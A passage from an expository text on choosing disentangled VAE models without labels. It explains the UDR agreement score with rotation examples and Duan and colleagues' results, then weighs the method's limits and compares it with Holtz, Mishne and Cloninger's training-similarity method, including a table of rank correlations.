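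[ Σᵦ (maxₐ Rₐᵦ)² / Σₐ Rₐᵦ + Σₐ (maxᵦ Rₐᵦ)² / Σᵦ Rₐᵦ ] / (d₁ + d₂)

where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of informative latents in the two models, meaning those whose divergence from the prior exceeds 0.01 nats. The outer sums include only these latents. Each fraction is large when a latent has one strong match in the other model and no weaker ones.

Suppose both models have two informative latents. If the latents match one to one, every fraction is 1, and so is the agreement. If one model's latents are rotated 10 degrees from the other's, the correlations are about 0.98 and 0.17, and the agreement falls to about 0.84. At 45 degrees, all the correlations are about 0.71, and the agreement falls to 0.35.

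Duan and colleagues applied UDR to 5,400 models, covering six methods on three data sets, each at six strengths with 50 seeds per strength. On dSprites and Shapes3D, UDR ranked the settings much as the BetaVAE score, the FactorVAE score, MIG and DCI disentanglement did, and they judged it comparable to these supervised scores for choosing models. They lacked a full set of labels for Cars3D, so they checked that ranking by eye. The latents of a high-ranked β-VAE had a consistent meaning across images, while those of a low-ranked one were hard to interpret. The ranking also correlated with performance on two later tasks, one about fairness in classification and one in reinforcement learning.

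Measuring agreement between models is a substantial answer to Locatello and colleagues' conclusion that good models seemingly can't be identified without labels. The label-free quantities they had tried were computed from one model at a time, and some of them don't change when the latents rotate, whereas agreement between models does. Agreement also gives every run a score, so a user can choose a run as well as a setting. However, the user has to train many models to keep one.

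The success of UDR suggests that good runs on these data sets share preferred axes. If near-ties were exact and common, even the best runs would settle at unrelated angles, and agreement between runs would be a poor guide to their quality.

The assumption that bad runs all differ from one another is less secure. Duan and colleagues support it with Rolínek and colleagues' theory and with experiments in which networks trained on the same task developed different internal codes. But in Jacobsen and Duraisamy's runs with a learned prior, the failed runs were all rotated by about 45 degrees. If half the runs find the factors and the other half are all rotated by 45 degrees, the runs within each group agree equally well, and UDR can't be used to identify the group that found the factors.

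The median can also fail to distinguish good runs when they are rare. If only a fifth of the runs are good, a good run is compared mostly with bad ones, and its median agreement may be no higher than theirs. The method therefore works best when most runs succeed, which is when choosing a run matters least.

Holtz, Mishne and Cloninger (2022), in *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors*, compared how models learn instead of the codes they end with. They recorded the decoder's internal activations for a fixed set of images after every pass through the data, and measured how similar the records were across seeds. On dSprites, they varied β and the number of latents, ranked the settings by this similarity, and compared the result with rankings by average supervised scores. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order.

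| Supervised score | 5 seeds | 10 seeds | 25 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | 0.54 ± 0.12 | 0.57 ± 0.06 | 0.61 ± 0.02 |
| FactorVAE | 0.56 ± 0.21 | 0.60 ± 0.09 | 0.60 ± 0.04 |
| MIG | 0.60 ± 0.07 | 0.65 ± 0.03 | 0.69 ± 0.02 |

This method gives one score to a whole group of seeds, so we can use it to choose a setting but not to pick out a good run. It also relies on distances between the activations for different images, which hardly change if we rotate the latents and let the decoder's first layer undo the rotation. The correlations probably reflect other differences between the settings, such as whether the model has a suitable number of latents.

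Neither method shows whether the axes shared across runs match the underlying factors. On Träuble and colleagues' Shapes3D images, in which size and viewing angle are correlated, every run could learn the same two mixtures of these factors. The runs would then agree perfectly, even though none had a latent that encodes size alone.
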